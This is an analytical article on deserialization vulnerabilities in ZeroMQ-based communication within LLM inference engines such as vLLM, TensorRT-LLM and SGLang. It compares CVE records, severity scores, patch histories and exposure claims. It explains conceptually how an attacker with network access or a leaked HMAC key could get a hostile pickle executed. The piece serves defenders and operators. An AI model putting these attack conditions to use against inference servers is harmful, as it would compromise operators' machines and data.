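Suppose the main process wants to send a request to a worker, and both received the same random key at startup. The main process pickles the request, computes the tag and sends both. On the worker's side, a check of this kind looks roughly like this in Python:

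```python
expected = hmac.digest(key, message, "sha256")
if not hmac.compare_digest(expected, tag):
    raise ValueError("message not authenticated")
request = pickle.loads(message)
```

An attacker who reaches the socket without the key can send a hostile pickle, but has to guess its tag. A guess at a 256-bit tag has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right, and if it is wrong, the program stops before it reaches `pickle.loads`. Altering a genuine message also fails, because the old tag no longer matches. The attacker could record a genuine message and resend it, which would pass this simple check, but that only repeats something the engine itself sent.

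If the key leaks, the attacker can compute a correct tag for the hostile pickle. The comparison then succeeds and the last line runs the attacker's command. The same key creates and checks tags, so any process that can check messages can also forge them, and an attacker who takes over one worker can attack every other process that shares its key.

The HMAC key could plausibly leak. NVIDIA's code defines an environment variable for passing the key to a process. On Linux, another process running as the same user may be able to read such variables, according to vLLM's security documentation, which discusses credentials in general. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that required this same-user access. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47472* (2026), it let an attacker cause deserialization in TensorRT-LLM's communication between processes, in versions up to 1.3.0 rc16. An HMAC can't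 stop an attacker who can read the key, though the record doesn't mention a stolen one.

### A 9.3 that isn't in the record

Oligo Security writes that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated the TensorRT-LLM flaw 9.3. GCVE's copy of the NVD entry contains only NVIDIA's score of 8.8 and has the status "awaiting analysis". That score is high for a local attack because NVIDIA assumed the damage could spread beyond TensorRT-LLM.

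Oligo doesn't show how the 9.3 score was calculated. An assessor could get 9.3 by keeping NVIDIA's assumptions but with an attacker who needs no privileges, or by scoring an easy network attack under CVSS 4.0, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether the assessor assumed a remote attacker.

NVIDIA released its fix with its *Security Bulletin* (2025) on 29 April. The next day, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) said that local attackers could exploit the flaw, which was in socket-based communication between processes. Oligo's description of these as TCP sockets is consistent with this, because a TCP socket can be limited to the loopback interface. But if an operator exposed the socket to a network, NVIDIA's score would understate the risk.

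### vLLM left its old engine unfixed

Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed "by replacing the vulnerable V0 engine with a safe V1 default". But according to the advisory text on NVD, vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix it, because V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a fix would be "fairly invasive". They told anyone using the affected setup to keep it on a secure network. The Hacker News correctly listed the issue in November as not fixed but addressed by the switch to V1. The new default did not protect anyone who had deliberately gone back to V0.

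The records also disagree about which versions are affected. GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025) lists 0.10.0 as the fixed version but also states that the maintainers won't fix the flaw, and it doesn't explain what changed in that release. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version. A scanner could therefore flag version 0.9.0 or pass it, depending on which record it uses, so the cautious choice is 0.10.0 or later.

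An earlier record from March 2025, OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025), described unsafe unpickling in the same message queue in version 0.6.2. It scored the flaw 9.8, treating it as one an attacker could exploit over the network without privileges. The 8.0 score from May is more realistic because a stranger can't simply connect to the machines that unpickle network messages.

vLLM kept the queue after V0, and in its source code as of June 2026, readers on other machines still pass what they receive to `pickle.loads`. The advisory's statement that V1 isn't affected may well have been true in May 2025, but any deployment that uses this queue between machines still depends on the writer being trustworthy. The writer now binds its network socket to one address instead of all interfaces, which limits who can connect to it but doesn't protect the readers from a compromised writer.

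vLLM's current documentation is open about this. It treats a whole Ray cluster (Ray is software for running a program across several machines) as a single trust domain. Ray's own security model says that anyone who can connect to the cluster can run code on any machine in it. So in a Ray deployment, an attacker who has taken over the primary probably doesn't need the pickle flaw to reach the others. With one of its Ray components, vLLM also copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to workers on other machines by default, and these may include cloud storage keys.

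Operators therefore have to protect the whole group. The documentation recommends a firewall that blocks all incoming connections except those to the API server's port, and lets only trusted machines reach internal ports. The firewall matters even on a single machine, because PyTorch can open a coordination socket that listens on all network interfaces.

### SGLang and Sarathi-Serve

In November 2025, Oligo reported that Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and that SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged its analysis but only partly fixed the problem. Oligo didn't say what SGLang's fixes lacked. Neither flaw has a CVE record to show which versions are safe or whether the developers have fully fixed it since.

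SGLang's later CVEs concern other parts of its code. According to CERT/CC, version 0.5.10 fixed the flaws Orca had reported in the broker and the encoder code. But in May 2026, Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* described another ZeroMQ socket, in the scheduler for image and video models, which unpickled messages from anyone who could reach it. Antiproof had told the maintainers in March. By May they hadn't responded, and there was no patch.

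By default, that scheduler's socket accepts only local connections. But every serving example in SGLang's installation guide sets the server's address to `0.0.0.0` (all interfaces), and the scheduler uses the same setting. An operator who follows the guide to open the API to users can easily open the scheduler to them as well.

In July 2026, CERT/CC reported that SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still on by default. CERT/CC also described a flaw in the backup system that month, and again there was no patch and no reply from the maintainers. It advised operators to restrict network access and set `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false.

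### NVIDIA's further fixes in 2026

On 20 May 2026, NVIDIA disclosed more deserialization flaws in TensorRT-LLM and advised users in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) to move to version 1.2.1. The flaw closest to the original is in the server for MPI (Message Passing Interface), a standard way for many processes to work on one job. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) lists versions before 1.2 as affected.

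It is probably a different connection built on the same ZeroMQ class. In March, the NVIDIA developer yibinl-nvidia (2026), in *[TRTLLM-11176][fix] Security Issue Fix cherry pick* added security fixes to the 1.2 release. The fixes passed HMAC keys to the MPI session and to the `ZeroMqQueue` it used. The change doesn't name a CVE, but the security company Corgea lists it among its references for the May flaws. The queue uses the HMAC only when it receives a non-empty key, so NVIDIA could protect one connection in 2025 and leave another open.

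INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24142* (2026) covers a different path, the serialized handles that one process uses to give another access to model weights. For these, NVIDIA used a restricted unpickler, which still reads pickle but imports only approved classes and functions. According to Corgea, the approved list first included everything in PyTorch's modules, and NVIDIA later narrowed it to the specific classes it needed.

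Such a list is hard to get right. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) reported a flaw with a severity score of 8.4 in a restricted unpickler that TensorRT-LLM uses for model weights. A msgpack decoder that returns only plain data doesn't need such a list.

Another July flaw closely fits the ShadowMQ pattern. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) describes "unauthorized zeroMQ deserialization" in TensorRT-LLM's visual generation server, more than 14 months after NVIDIA's first fix. The flaw's severity score is only 6.4 because NVIDIA assumed a difficult local attack by someone who already had high privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) lists versions up to 1.3.0 rc11 as affected, so the 1.2.1 update from May didn't fix the flaw.

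The disagreement over who could carry out an attack also continued. For the MPI flaw, Corgea reports NVIDIA's severity score of 7.5 alongside NVD's 9.8, which assumes a network attacker with no privileges. Corgea thinks the risk depends on whether someone untrusted can influence the internal messages. That is unlikely on a machine with one user, but quite possible on a GPU cluster where different customers submit jobs.

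### How many servers could attackers reach?

Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet and says that some clearly belonged to production inference servers. It doesn't say how many did, which engines those servers ran or whether the versions were vulnerable. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and finding a socket doesn't show what the program does with the messages it receives.

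vLLM is a good example of the difference. An exposed socket on a vLLM primary would add to Oligo's count, but a stranger couldn't use it for the pickle attack. The stranger would receive the data meant for the other machines, which OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j* describes as internal state of no use to an attacker. The count does show that people leave ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. It isn't an estimate of how many AI servers an attacker could have taken over.

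There is no good evidence that anyone was attacked this way. CISA recorded no exploitation of the Llama Stack flaw in October 2024, or of the TensorRT-LLM flaw in May 2025. One vulnerability database lists the Llama Stack flaw as "actively exploited", but neither CISA's assessment nor Oligo's reports describe an incident to support this. Oligo warns of cryptocurrency mining, but its example is ShadowRay, a separate campaign.

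However, CISA's assessments are weak evidence of safety. According to the timestamps in GCVE's copy, CISA assessed the TensorRT-LLM flaw 46 minutes after NVIDIA published the record, which left hardly any time for attacks to come to light. A year later, on 19 May 2026, the EPSS estimate of the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days was about 0.6%. For the SGLang broker, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) gives 1.8% and reproduces a CISA assessment that records a proof of concept but no active exploitation.

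An attack through an internal socket might also go unnoticed, since operators may not log that traffic. I put more weight on the conditions each attack needed than on the lack of reported victims.

### Flaws without CVE numbers

Oligo cites the SGLang and Sarathi-Serve flaws as examples of shadow vulnerabilities and argues that companies can't rely on CVE lists. It has a commercial interest in this argument, and its report ends by describing its own product, which watches programs as they run and, according to Oligo, detects when a call to `recv_pyobj` leads to `pickle.loads`. Oligo provides no test of how well the product works or how often it raises false alarms.

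Modular's flaw had no public CVE record for about five months after the patch, so a scanner that relied on those records couldn't have flagged the unpatched versions. Runtime detection is one way to address that gap, but developers can also search source code for `pickle.loads` without a CVE, and operators can close internal ports without knowing which engine has a flaw.

A CVE doesn't guarantee a fix either. SGLang's scheduler and backup system both had flaws that received CVE numbers in 2026, and neither had been patched when the researchers published their findings.
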